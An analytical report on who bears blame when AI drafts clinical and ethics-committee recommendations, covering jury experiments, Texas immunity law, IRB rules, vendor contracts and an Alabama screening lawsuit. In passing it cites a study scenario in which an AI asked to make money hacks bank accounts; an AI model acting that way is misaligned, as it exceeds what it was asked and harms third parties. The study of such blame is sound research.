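Doctors have started to worry that they will be blamed for harm caused by AI recommendations. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip, because the clinician may absorb liability for the system's errors. National Health Service guidance in England requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Yet the professional often has no say in how the system works and cannot see how it reached its recommendation.

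Lawton and colleagues also explain why an English patient's lawyer would probably sue the clinician. To sue the software company, the lawyer would have to prove a defect in an opaque product under a 1987 law that may not cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the hospital, as the employer, pays the damages. But the hospital pays on this basis only if a court first finds the clinician at fault, and the clinician's reputation suffers even when the hospital pays.

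*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of UK doctors had also received complaints about doctors misusing AI. Real cases are still too few to show a pattern, so researchers give people invented cases and ask whom they blame.

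### Blaming the hospital, the person or the machine

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 299 people, nearly all of them in the UK, how they would react to a hospital after something went wrong with a patient's care. Participants rated the hospital's responsibility at an average of 4.7 when a physician had acted alone, 5.1 when a physician had worked with AI, and 5.8 when the AI had acted alone. They were also more inclined to complain and sue when AI was involved.

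A second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways of combining physician and AI, which the researchers called autonomous, sequential and interactive. Interactive collaboration lowered the hospital's rating to 4.9, about the same as for a physician alone (4.8). The hospital's ratings under the autonomous and sequential arrangements, 5.7 and 5.4, were not reliably different from its rating for AI alone (5.6). People were also less inclined to complain about interactive collaboration than about AI alone. They seemed less inclined to sue, too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

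These results don't necessarily contradict Elish's theory, even though the hospital attracted more blame rather than less. The ratings concerned only the hospital, and people can blame a hospital more for using AI without blaming the physician any less.

Other experiments did measure blame for individuals. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome if the person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human. That fits the crumple zone well. But in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts, and they judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure. For example, they rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 and the user's at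 38. People would probably judge an ethics consultant more harshly than that user, because the user made an innocent request and never saw the plan, whereas the consultant reads the model's draft and puts their name to it.

A court can't fine a language model, so any blame people place on it must shift elsewhere or disappear. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where it goes by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a company's data. Each juror divided 100 points of fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the points again without it.

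About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them started with identical figures for a case about a leaked manuscript but reacted differently when they could no longer blame the AI:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One juror afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
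| The remaining juror afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The juror who ended with 55 points for the deployer treated the AI like an employee whose faults belong to the employer. The juror who ended with 47 increased everyone's share in proportion, and the one who ended with 30 moved fault from the deployer to the victim and the user. The deployer did not take on all of the AI's fault in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). In 26 of 95 judgements (27%), the victim or the user received more fault than proportional scaling would explain.

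None of these cases was medical. But if people treated the dialysis case in the same way, the hospital would be the deployer, the consultant the user, and the patient the victim. Some of the model's share of the blame would go to the consultant, and some might even go to the patient for never having named anyone to speak for them.

*From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while physicians more often named developers and institutions.

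### When following the machine is a defence

In a 2021 experiment on Americans eligible for jury service, Kevin Tobia and colleagues found little sign that malpractice law would discourage doctors from taking unusual advice from AI. Lawyers had worried that it would, because courts tend to favour standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter there as jurors' opinions do in the United States.

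Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor chose her dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

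| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were judged 0.42 points more favorably when the AI supported their decision, whichever dose they gave. The harm to the patient was the same in every version, so this protection came only from agreeing with the AI. The German results were less uniform. Among physicians, the AI's support clearly helped a doctor who departed from standard care but not one who followed it. Among other German adults, the pattern was reversed.

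The contrast between agreeing and disagreeing with an AI is sharper in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and almost 75% when the AI had found it.

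Information about error rates changed these verdicts. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, only a third of these participants sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks that without this information people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

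This is less reassuring than it first appears for the dialysis consultant, who also missed something that a machine had missed. A radiologist and an AI read the same scan, so if a good AI misses the bleeding, it was probably hard to see. But a language model can leave a note out of a summary even when the note is legible and easy to find with a search. The model's omission is therefore weak evidence of whether the consultant could have found the note, and a jury that understood this might be less forgiving.

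How a doctor works also affects the verdict. In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team again described a radiologist who missed something that the AI had flagged. Almost 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% if they had looked twice. The mistake and the harm were the same, so participants apparently gave credit for visible diligence. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a second look would help if the AI had also missed the problem.

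These experiments conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Choi and colleagues compared hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. Tacconelli and colleagues assumed the hospital had AI and asked only about the doctor's decision. A hospital can therefore attract more blame by buying a system while its doctors attract less by following its recommendations. The person most likely to become the crumple zone seems to be someone who wrongly rejected the machine's recommendation, or who was supposed to be watching the machine and looked away.

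### Faulted for following and for overriding

A clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information by rejecting a right one, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* cites a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article that describes a "no-win" position in which physicians must rely on tools they may not understand and still answer fully for the outcome. Psychiatric physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* raised both concerns. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about what would happen if a tool flagged a patient and they disagreed.

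But the two risks aren't equal. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious.

The brain bleeding figures give a rough idea of how strong that incentive could be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a machine's advice is wrong, and cares only about avoiding blame. If they follow wrong advice, half of the jurors will blame them. If they override right advice, three quarters will. Following is the safer choice for the reviewer whenever

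$$0.50\,p < 0.75\,(1 - p)$$

which is true for any *p* below 0.6. The reviewer would follow advice that they thought had a 55% chance of being wrong. If overriding after a second look attracted blame only 53% of the time, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.51, and the reviewer would have almost no reason to favour the machine. Real reviewers care about patients too, and figures from one invented lawsuit won't apply everywhere. Still, this is one more reason why a reviewer who has noticed a problem in a draft might approve it anyway.

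Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to refuse the risk and switch the system off. They also worry about clinicians involved in an error, who often blame themselves and in some cases become seriously depressed. Many recover partly by learning how to prevent the next error, but if nobody can explain why the AI went wrong, they can learn only not to use it. Other clinicians may hesitate. Shefali Patil, who co-wrote the *JAMA Health Forum* article, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* that this hesitation directly threatens patients.

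Patil and her co-authors want hospitals to train physicians in when to trust AI and give them feedback, instead of expecting each physician to work it out alone. Lawton and colleagues would change what the AI produces. In one of their designs, it predicts the effects of each treatment or highlights relevant data, and the clinician and patient make the decision together. A version for ethics consultations could point to every page of the chart that mentions the patient's wishes, without recommending anything. The consultant would have no recommendation to follow or override, but would still have to consider whether the model had missed a page. Other proposals, including those of the American Medical Association, would move some of the liability away from physicians.

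### Who is nearest to the harm in an ethics case

These experiments were about treatment, diagnosis and commercial products, so we can only infer how their results apply to ethics committees. The dialysis case also differs from a cockpit, where the person working with the machine is the one closest to the harm. The consultant worked with the language model, but the attending physician was closest to the harm.

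An outsider would probably blame the physician first, who was treating the patient and stopped the dialysis. The committee only gave advice, and most people outside the hospital won't know it exists. A lawyer who reasoned as Lawton and colleagues describe would also find the physician an easy target.

The physician could probably have found the note. They could open the chart, and they had more time than the pilots of Flight 447, who had less than five minutes, in the dark, with alarms going off. It would therefore be wrong to treat the physician like the Therac-25 technicians, who had no independent way to check what the display showed.

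The physician, however, had good reason to think that someone had already checked what the patient wanted, since finding that out is a large part of what an ethics consultation is for. The physician could fairly take some of the blame, but if they took all of it, they would be a moral crumple zone for the consultant, the committee and the hospital as well as for the model.

An inquiry inside the hospital would be more likely to blame the consultant, whose name is on the recommendation. The consultant deserves more blame than the physician, but managers might find it convenient to blame no one else. If the hospital left its consultant no time to read charts, its managers could still blame the consultant, much as the managers at Three Mile Island could blame the operators.

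Everyone involved might also escape most of the blame. The physician can say they followed a unanimous committee, the committee can say it followed an experienced consultant, and the consultant can say they used the tool the hospital had chosen. Each of these defences would work fairly well if people are as lenient towards those who follow ethics advice as Tacconelli's participants were towards doctors who agreed with the hospital's AI.

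All of this assumes that everyone agrees something went wrong. The harm in each of these experiments was undisputed, and Tacconelli and colleagues even told participants that the doctor's decision had caused it. Ethics cases are rarely that clear. If the chart had contained no note, some people would have called the patient's death a mistake and others a mercy, and probably no one would have been blamed. A committee is therefore more likely to be blamed for missing a fact than for accepting a model's poor moral reasoning. If its members respond to that risk, they will check the model's summary more carefully than its argument.

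The consequences of wrongly overriding the AI also differ. A radiologist who wrongly rejects an AI's warning may leave a patient untreated. A physician who wrongly rejects advice to stop dialysis prolongs a treatment that may be a burden, and colleagues may well criticise the decision, but the physician can still stop the treatment next week. A physician who follows the advice cannot undo it. When a draft recommends something irreversible, a reviewer with doubts has a strong moral reason to wait, even if agreeing would be safer for their career.

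In research, the investigator is usually the person most directly involved when a participant is injured. But a research ethics committee can't say that it only gave advice, because the study could not have started without its approval. If its members had relied on a model's summary that left out a known side effect, the investigator could reasonably point out that they also had the full protocol.

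Time might help in the dialysis case, as it did with the Therac-25. A hospital that finds the note a month later can trace how the summary omitted it, before a newspaper blames anyone. The consultant could have made blame easier to assign, and perhaps prevented the death, by writing in the chart that a model had produced the summary and that no one had searched for the patient's wishes. The physician would then have had a reason to search and much less excuse for not searching.

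## What committee members and their institutions answer for

A formal duty to answer for a recommendation has to come from a statute, a court, a professional body or an employer. Clinical ethics committees have few such duties, and some states give their members immunity. Research ethics committees work under stricter rules, most of which were written long before a board could use a language model to read a protocol.

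### Liability for advice

A committee's legal position depends partly on how much power it has. Pope (2011), in *Legal Briefing*, sorts ethics committees by whether clinicians must consult them and whether clinicians must follow their advice. In most US hospitals, clinicians don't have to do either. New York requires consultation in some disputes, but under its statute the advice is "advisory and nonbinding" in all but three situations.

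Some committees have more power over patients like the one on dialysis. When Pope wrote, Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia and Tennessee allowed an ethics committee to act as surrogate for a patient with no family or close friend available. Members of such a committee consent to or refuse treatment on the patient's behalf, so if they approve a model's draft, they can't say they only gave advice.

When a committee only advises, the physician still decides whether to follow the advice, which gives the members some legal distance from any harm. Lawyers told Kusterbeck that patients rarely sue ethicists, and one, Edward Grant, said there was no track record of courts holding ethicists liable. But a judge won't automatically dismiss an ethicist from a lawsuit, because the care team relies at least partly on the advice. A patient's lawyer could argue that the ethicist failed to gather necessary information,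 such as the patient's end-of-life wishes, and the dialysis consultant would have trouble answering that argument.

Kristin Pierson, a malpractice defence lawyer in Atlanta, told Kusterbeck about a case in which doctors presumed that an 18-year-old patient was brain dead but could not confirm it because she was pregnant. The ethics team recommended ending life support, and the hospital was sued for negligence over the recommendation. The committee's chair had to explain the reasoning under oath in a pretrial deposition. The hospital then won on the underlying malpractice claims, so the claim about the ethics advice never went to trial.

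A deposition is a forum in Bovens's sense, at least for asking questions. A chair who had only lightly edited a model's draft would have found this deposition very uncomfortable.

Following a committee's recommendation can also protect the physician. In Maryland, if surrogates of equal rank disagree and the committee makes a recommendation, a physician who follows it is not liable for acting without valid consent. Delaware has a similar rule that also covers criminal charges and professional discipline, according to Pope. These rules make sense if the committee has thought about the case, but the physician gets the same protection if the committee has approved a draft without checking it.

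*Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* raises a related worry that human committees can separate discretion over a decision from responsibility for it. This happens when a committee gives clinicians finished advice instead of helping them reach a conclusion, because the clinicians are still responsible for the decision. If the committee takes its advice from a model, the discretion moves even further from the clinicians.

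### Two kinds of immunity in Texas

Texas protects committee members under one statute and the people who act on a committee's findings under another.

Under Texas law, a member of a medical committee is not liable for damages over a recommendation if they acted without malice and reasonably believed that "the facts known to the committee member" justified it. This protection is in *Texas Peer Review Statute*, the law firm Horty, Springer & Mattern's copy of the text, updated in April 2026. The statute defines a medical committee to include any committee of a hospital, so it appears to cover ethics committees.

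This wording helps a member who has read only a summary. As far as the dialysis committee knew, the patient had expressed no preference. A lawyer could argue that believing an unchecked summary was unreasonable, but the test still starts from what the members knew, not what they could have found out. A member who opens the chart and finds the note can no longer rely on ignorance, so the immunity gives members no legal reason to look.

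The same statute makes a committee's records and proceedings confidential and protects them from subpoena, except for records the hospital keeps in the regular course of business. Confidentiality encourages members to speak frankly, and immunity presumably makes it easier to recruit volunteers. Together they also make it hard for anyone outside the hospital to question the members.

The other statute, in the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, applies when a physician refuses to honour a treatment decision made by or for a patient who is incompetent or cannot communicate. An ethics or medical committee that excludes the physician must review the refusal. The person who speaks for the patient gets at least seven days' notice of the meeting, may attend, and receives a written explanation of the decision. They also learn each participating member's first name, last initial and title.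 If the committee agrees that the treatment is medically inappropriate and no other hospital takes the patient, the obligation to provide most life-sustaining treatment ends after 25 days. Older accounts, including Pope's, give these periods as 48 hours and ten days because they predate the 2023 amendments.

A physician or hospital that follows this procedure has immunity from civil and criminal liability, and the licensing board can't discipline the physician for following it. The provision doesn't mention committee members, who have to rely on the general protection.

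A model's draft could put this immunity at risk. The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life. It must consider other matters, such as whether the treatment would cause severe pain that its benefits don't outweigh, or would go against the patient's clearly documented wishes. A language model could easily write that further treatment is pointless given the patient's quality of life. If the committee adopted that sentence as its reason, the physician and the hospital might lose their immunity.

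The dialysis case would probably come under a different section, because nobody was asking the hospital to continue treatment. When a patient has no guardian, agent or available relative, the decision must be based on what the patient would want, if that is known. A second physician must also agree, so a 7 to 0 vote wouldn't be enough by itself. That physician can be someone not involved in the patient's treatment or a representative of the ethics committee. But a representative who has read only the committee's draft is relying on the same summary as the first physician.

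### Codes, certificates and discipline

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities has a code of ethics for people who do ethics consultations, including committee members. Its standards include being competent, managing conflicts of interest, protecting confidentiality and communicating responsibly. The code predates chatbots, but a consultant who doesn't know what a summariser tends to leave out can hardly be competent to rely on one.

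Consultants can also earn a certificate. In *Certifying Clinical Ethics*, Klugman quotes the certifying commission, which describes the certificate as an endorsement of a consultant's knowledge, expertise and skills, including analysis and moral reasoning. Hospitals don't have to hire certified consultants, but an advocate of the certificate in *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* hopes they will come to feel they should.

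Professional standards can increase a consultant's legal risk, because a patient's lawyer can measure the consultant's work against them. Sotomayor, Spevak and Grant (2024), in *Professionalization of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, ask whether consultants now need protection from liability, as other professionals do. The risk is partly good for accountability, because it is difficult to show that a consultant did the job badly without a written standard for doing it well.

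Few bodies can discipline a consultant. A physician or nurse who gives ethics advice can lose their licence for serious misconduct, but there is no ethicist's licence that a philosopher or chaplain could lose. The certifying commission can influence only people who want its certificate. In practice, the employer is often the only body that can penalise a consultant. In the dialysis case, the hospital that chose the tool and set the workload would also judge whether the consultant had been careless.

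### Where a model fits under the Common Rule

The Common Rule, the US policy that governs most federally funded research on people, requires an IRB to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The institution must also keep a list of the members' names, degrees and relevant experience.

Unless a study qualifies for a shorter procedure, the board reviews it at a meeting with a majority of members present, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve it. On a board of seven, a meeting needs only four members, and three of them can approve a study.

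A board may invite individuals with special expertise to help, but these experts cannot vote. A model that summarises a protocol plays a similar role, but it seems more accurate to treat it as a tool, like a search engine, than as an individual. The rule has no provision about such tools, so members can use one, but they must still decide for themselves whether the study meets the criteria for approval, including whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

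Expedited review is mainly for certain kinds of low-risk study and for minor changes to approved ones. The chair or an experienced member can review an application alone and may approve it or require changes, but only the full board can refuse it. This protects investigators from being turned down by one person. But if a model has drafted a favourable review, a reviewer who agrees can finish immediately, while one who thinks the study shouldn't happen has to take it to a board meeting.

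A model's draft is most likely to decide the outcome in expedited review, because no colleague is there to notice what is missing. Responsibility is also clearest in expedited review, because one person approved the study.

The minutes of a full meeting must record who attended, what the board did, how many members voted each way, and how it resolved any controversial issues. They must also give the basis for requiring changes to a study or refusing it, but they need not explain an approval. So if a board approves a model's draft without discussion, its minutes can be complete without giving any reasons.

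When a board fails, its institution often faces consequences. Ellen Roche, a volunteer, died in a study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators found that an inadequate search of the literature on the drug's risks had contributed to her death, and partly blamed both the study's investigator and the IRB. Regulators briefly suspended most of the university's federally funded research on people. In 1989, a patient's family won a lawsuit against a Quebec hospital over negligence by members of its research ethics board and others. *Research ethics committees in a tight spot* describes how South African committees can be held to account by the national research ethics council, their host institutions, and the courts.

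### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the review company Advarra, argue in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* that research oversight urgently needs rules about AI. They cover IRBs, the biosafety committees that review work with engineered genetic material, and the committees that review animal experiments. They found very little guidance from government agencies, professional organisations or universities.

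Institutions have a financial reason to want AI's help. Among accredited organisations in 2023, annual IRB budgets ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million. But the tools that Hosseini and colleagues review performed poorly. In one survey of 42 applications built on ChatGPT, only five could describe what an IRB does, what kinds of research it reviews and what informed consent requires. In another test, none of three chatbots dealt consistently with quorum across ten IRB scenarios. Current models would probably do much better, so these results are a weak basis for permanent rules.

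Other arguments in the paper don't depend on how good the models are. One compares ethics review with scientific publishing. If a model puts an error into a published article, thousands of readers could notice it and the journal can retract the article. Applications to these committees are not published, so an error may stay hidden until somebody is hurt.

An author who discloses using AI still takes responsibility for the article, and Hosseini and colleagues accept that this is enough for publishing. An ethics application is different because it is supposed to show that the researchers have thought about the risks themselves. If a model did the thinking, disclosing this doesn't make the researchers any better prepared to run the study. Much the same is true of a committee that discloses that a model drafted its recommendation.

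Hosseini and colleagues also argue that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee quality or safety. They cite retracted journal articles, including one with an AI-generated picture of a rat with absurd genitals. Authors, editors, peer reviewers and copyeditors had all handled such articles without stopping them. Because these people may lack training or a reason to care, Hosseini and colleagues want humans to be "in charge" as well as in the loop. They also want experts in each field to name tasks that nobody may delegate to AI.

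Retractions show that a series of human checks can fail, but not how often, because errors caught before publication don't lead to retractions. Experiments on automation bias are better evidence for the same conclusion. It is harder to say what being in charge requires. The dialysis committee was in charge by any formal test, since it could have rejected the draft, asked for the chart or postponed the vote.

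The paper's practical suggestions are more useful. Regulators could state that an AI system can't count towards a quorum or vote, although Hosseini and colleagues know of no board that has tried this. Committees could use a model after finishing their own review, to look for overlooked issues or inconsistency with earlier decisions. For expedited review, a person would first decide that an application qualifies, and a model would then check that the required parts are there. These arrangements all keep the model's draft from coming first. They save less time than having a model read everything beforehand, which may be why universities are building systems that do that instead.

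Local knowledge matters too, most clearly in biosafety. A plan for containing a microbe may suit one laboratory but not another with different equipment and staff. US rules require every biosafety committee to include at least two community members who have no tie to the institution and represent the people living nearby. A model can compare the plan with similar ones in the literature, but its output can't replace the neighbours' consent to the risk.

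Germany's medical ethics committees agreed in November 2026 that humans must stay responsible for decisions, but they have not yet worked out the details. Georg Schmidt, who chairs their association, expects AI to change their work substantially in the coming years, Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported. The committees will hold further meetings to write their own guidelines. Those guidelines will need to specify which humans are responsible, because "humans" could mean the chair, the members, the office staff who ran the model, or all of them.

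### Choosing a model can change the advice

Committee members usually don't choose the model they use. The institution does, and its choice can affect what they recommend.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, shows how much medical ethics recommendations differ between models. The researchers asked five models whether to take a proposed action in each of 60 dilemmas, which covered clinical practice, technology, research ethics and public health. They put every question to each model three times, with settings that reduced random variation.

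| Model | Answers in favour of the action | Cases with the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% |

Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, output "yes" far less often than the other four models. The differences among those four could have been due to chance.

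But models with similar totals can still give different answers in individual cases. Claude refused to answer one question, which left 59 cases that all five models answered. All five gave the same answer in 32 of these. In 13 of the other 27, only Llama's answer differed. In the remaining 14, about a quarter of the 59 cases, the other four models differed among themselves.

Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time on average, but some of that agreement would happen by chance because most answers were no. The study corrects for this with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

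$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.55 implies that chance would produce agreement of about 53%, since (0.79 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) is about 0.55. The models achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. For research ethics, kappa was only 0.18, but that figure is based on nine cases, and the true value could easily be much higher or lower.

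The study has no answer key, so it can't show which model gave better advice. The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, which is far less detail than a consultant would have about a patient, and no trained ethicist helped write them. The models tested are no longer the newest. Even so, a hospital that chooses one model over another is probably changing the advice in some of its cases, and the committee may never find out which ones. Asking the same model again is a poor way to find out, because Claude and Llama each repeated their own answers every time but often disagreed with each other.

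### What governance guidance asks of executives

The institution also decides how long a consultant has for each case, what its AI policy allows, and whether staff may refuse to use the tool. A later section covers who is liable when a hospital makes a tool compulsory.

The American Medical Association and the consultancy Manatt Health published a guide to these decisions in 2025. Justice (2025) explains in *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* that the first of the guide's eight steps is to make executives accountable. These executives often include the chief medical officer, the chief nursing officer and the hospital's senior lawyer. Below them, advisory councils review each tool and specialty groups adapt it to their work. The hospital must also decide who is accountable for oversight and compliance.

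According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, a hospital's AI policy should at least cover permitted uses, prohibited uses (such as entering patients' health information into a public chatbot), transparency, how long to keep information, and training for everyone who uses AI. Relatively few organisations reported having well-developed AI governance at the time.

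These requirements are sensible, but they barely address ethics advice. Justice's list of executives includes no one from the ethics committee, and the permitted uses that Fierce Healthcare mentions are drafts of documents such as marketing materials and research summaries. A manager could reasonably read such a policy as allowing a model to draft an ethics recommendation, since that is also a draft. The hospital should address this use explicitly and consult the committee before buying the tool.

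The institution also has to pay for the checking that its policy requires. If a research office receives 700 applications a year and staff need an hour to compare each summary with the protocol, the checking takes 700 hours, or about a third of a full-time post. An executive who signs the policy without funding those hours makes the staff responsible for work they don't have time to do.

### Whether institutional responsibility excuses individuals

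The case for holding the institution responsible is strong. The institution controls the conditions under which people check drafts, and it can change them for every future patient. It can also pay compensation, which matters when committee members have immunity. In experiments, Choi and colleagues found that the public already seems inclined to hold hospitals responsible when AI is involved.

Members may check less carefully if they expect the hospital to take responsibility. Thompson objects that blaming an organisation as a whole can excuse every person inside it, and that objection applies here too. An executive can explain why the hospital bought the model, but not why stopping this patient's dialysis was right. If only the executive has to answer, nobody gives the reasons for the recommendation.

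This worry is a good reason to keep holding individuals responsible, but it doesn't count against holding institutions responsible too. Adding institutional responsibility doesn't reduce individual responsibility, so a hospital can be fully responsible for leaving a consultant no time to read charts while the consultant remains just as responsible for what they wrote.

How much each has to answer for depends on details that an inquiry could establish. If the hospital gave the consultant two hours to search the chart and required them to look for the patient's wishes, the consultant has little excuse for missing the note. If it gave them twenty minutes and told them to use the summary, most of the responsibility moves to whoever set those terms. The consultant is still partly responsible, because they could have disclosed that nobody had searched the chart.

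## What vendors and model developers answer for

In the dialysis case, the vendor and the model developer both contributed to the missed note, but their contracts had probably assigned responsibility for it to someone else before the patient arrived.

These contracts matter more while there is little case law. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company said in October 2025 that AI had not yet been central to any documented US malpractice case. In the same article, the law professor Sara Gerke says that under current law, physicians and hospitals carry the burden of liability.

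### How a contract moves responsibility

Suppose the hospital's contract with the vendor includes a disclaimer, common in software licences, that the tool's output is not professional advice. If the hospital complains about a bad draft, the vendor can answer that the hospital had no right to treat the draft as advice. That is a strange position for a company that sells a tool for drafting ethics recommendations, but the disclaimer makes it harder for the hospital to argue that its reliance was reasonable.

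Another clause leaves the final decision to the customer, so formally the vendor supplies only information, and the hospital and its staff make every decision about a patient.

The model developer also sets conditions. If the tool runs on Claude, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both the hospital and the vendor. The policy is meant to stop people using the company's products to "create or contribute to real-world harm", and it sets extra requirements for uses that "pose an elevated risk of harm". According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary of the terms, the requirements in the version effective from 12 November 2026 include review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI is involved when the model makes recommendations in fields such as medicine and law. An older Anthropic policy assigned responsibility explicitly: "Your business is responsible for the accuracy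 and appropriateness of that information."

Requiring human review is sensible, but it also shifts fault away from the developer. If nobody at the hospital reviews the draft, the hospital has broken the terms. If a reviewer misses an error, a qualified professional has approved the draft.

It is also unclear who is qualified to review an ethics recommendation, since ethics consultants are not licensed. A hospital could name a certified consultant, or a physician who has never studied ethics, and claim to have complied.

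The requirement may not apply inside a hospital. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) clarified that the company's high-risk rules covered output shown to consumers, not dealings between businesses. On that reading, a chatbot's recommendation to a patient's daughter needs a human reviewer, but a draft that only the hospital's consultant sees probably doesn't. The developer presumably expects professionals to check their own tools.

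The remaining clauses are about money. A liability cap limits what one party to the contract can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Model developers commonly offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims, but it does not cover claims over a patient's death. Some vendors also ask the hospital to indemnify them against claims from patient care.

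To see how these clauses work together, suppose the hospital pays the vendor $40,000 a year and a court awards the patient's estate $1 million:

- If the estate sues the hospital, the hospital pays the $1 million and tries to recover it from the vendor. The cap limits the recovery to $40,000, so the hospital bears the other $960,000.
- If the estate sues the vendor, the cap doesn't help the vendor, because the patient never agreed to it. But the vendor can use the indemnity to pass the bill to the hospital.

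The hospital pays at least 96% either way, unless the court refuses to enforce the indemnity, as courts sometimes do when a company uses one to avoid paying for its own negligence.

KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, argues that vendors' blanket disclaimers were tolerable when software scheduled appointments but aren't now that it writes suicide risk assessments. It says vendors should make clear claims about performance, define the intended use and offer real indemnities. A large hospital could probably negotiate some of this. For an ethics tool, it might ask for a higher liability cap when a summary omits a patient's recorded wishes, since both sides can check whether that happened. A small hospital with three ethics consultations a year would probably have to accept the standard terms.

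### The Alabama heart-screening case

A vendor's terms can't stop a patient from suing, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. But the terms can influence what a court thinks the vendor had a duty to do. The Supreme Court of Alabama considered this for medical software in its 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (reproduced on Justia).

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect at 56, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic, Isaac Health, licensed a screening programme from a Texas company, HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software compared each result with a set of rules and marked it normal or abnormal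 in a report. No doctor at HeartWise looked at the report before it went back to the clinic.

Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as within the normal range. One of the clinic's two doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner in effect told him that he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later, and a private autopsy found an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

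Under clause 2.4 of the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". When Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued, HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray machine, a tool whose results doctors interpret. The trial judge ruled for every defendant without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed about half of that ruling:

| Defendant | Negligence claim | Fraud claim |
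|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Failed | Could go ahead |
| Isaac Health | Could go ahead | Failed |
| The clinic's two doctors | Could go ahead | None made |

The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But under the licence, HeartWise itself could err only by entering data wrongly or using inaccurate rules in its software. Alicia Sampson alleged neither. She complained about misread tests, a missed diagnosis and the failure to send her husband to a cardiologist, and the court held that those tasks belonged to the doctors. Her own medical expert didn't blame HeartWise, and testified that its programme was for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it.

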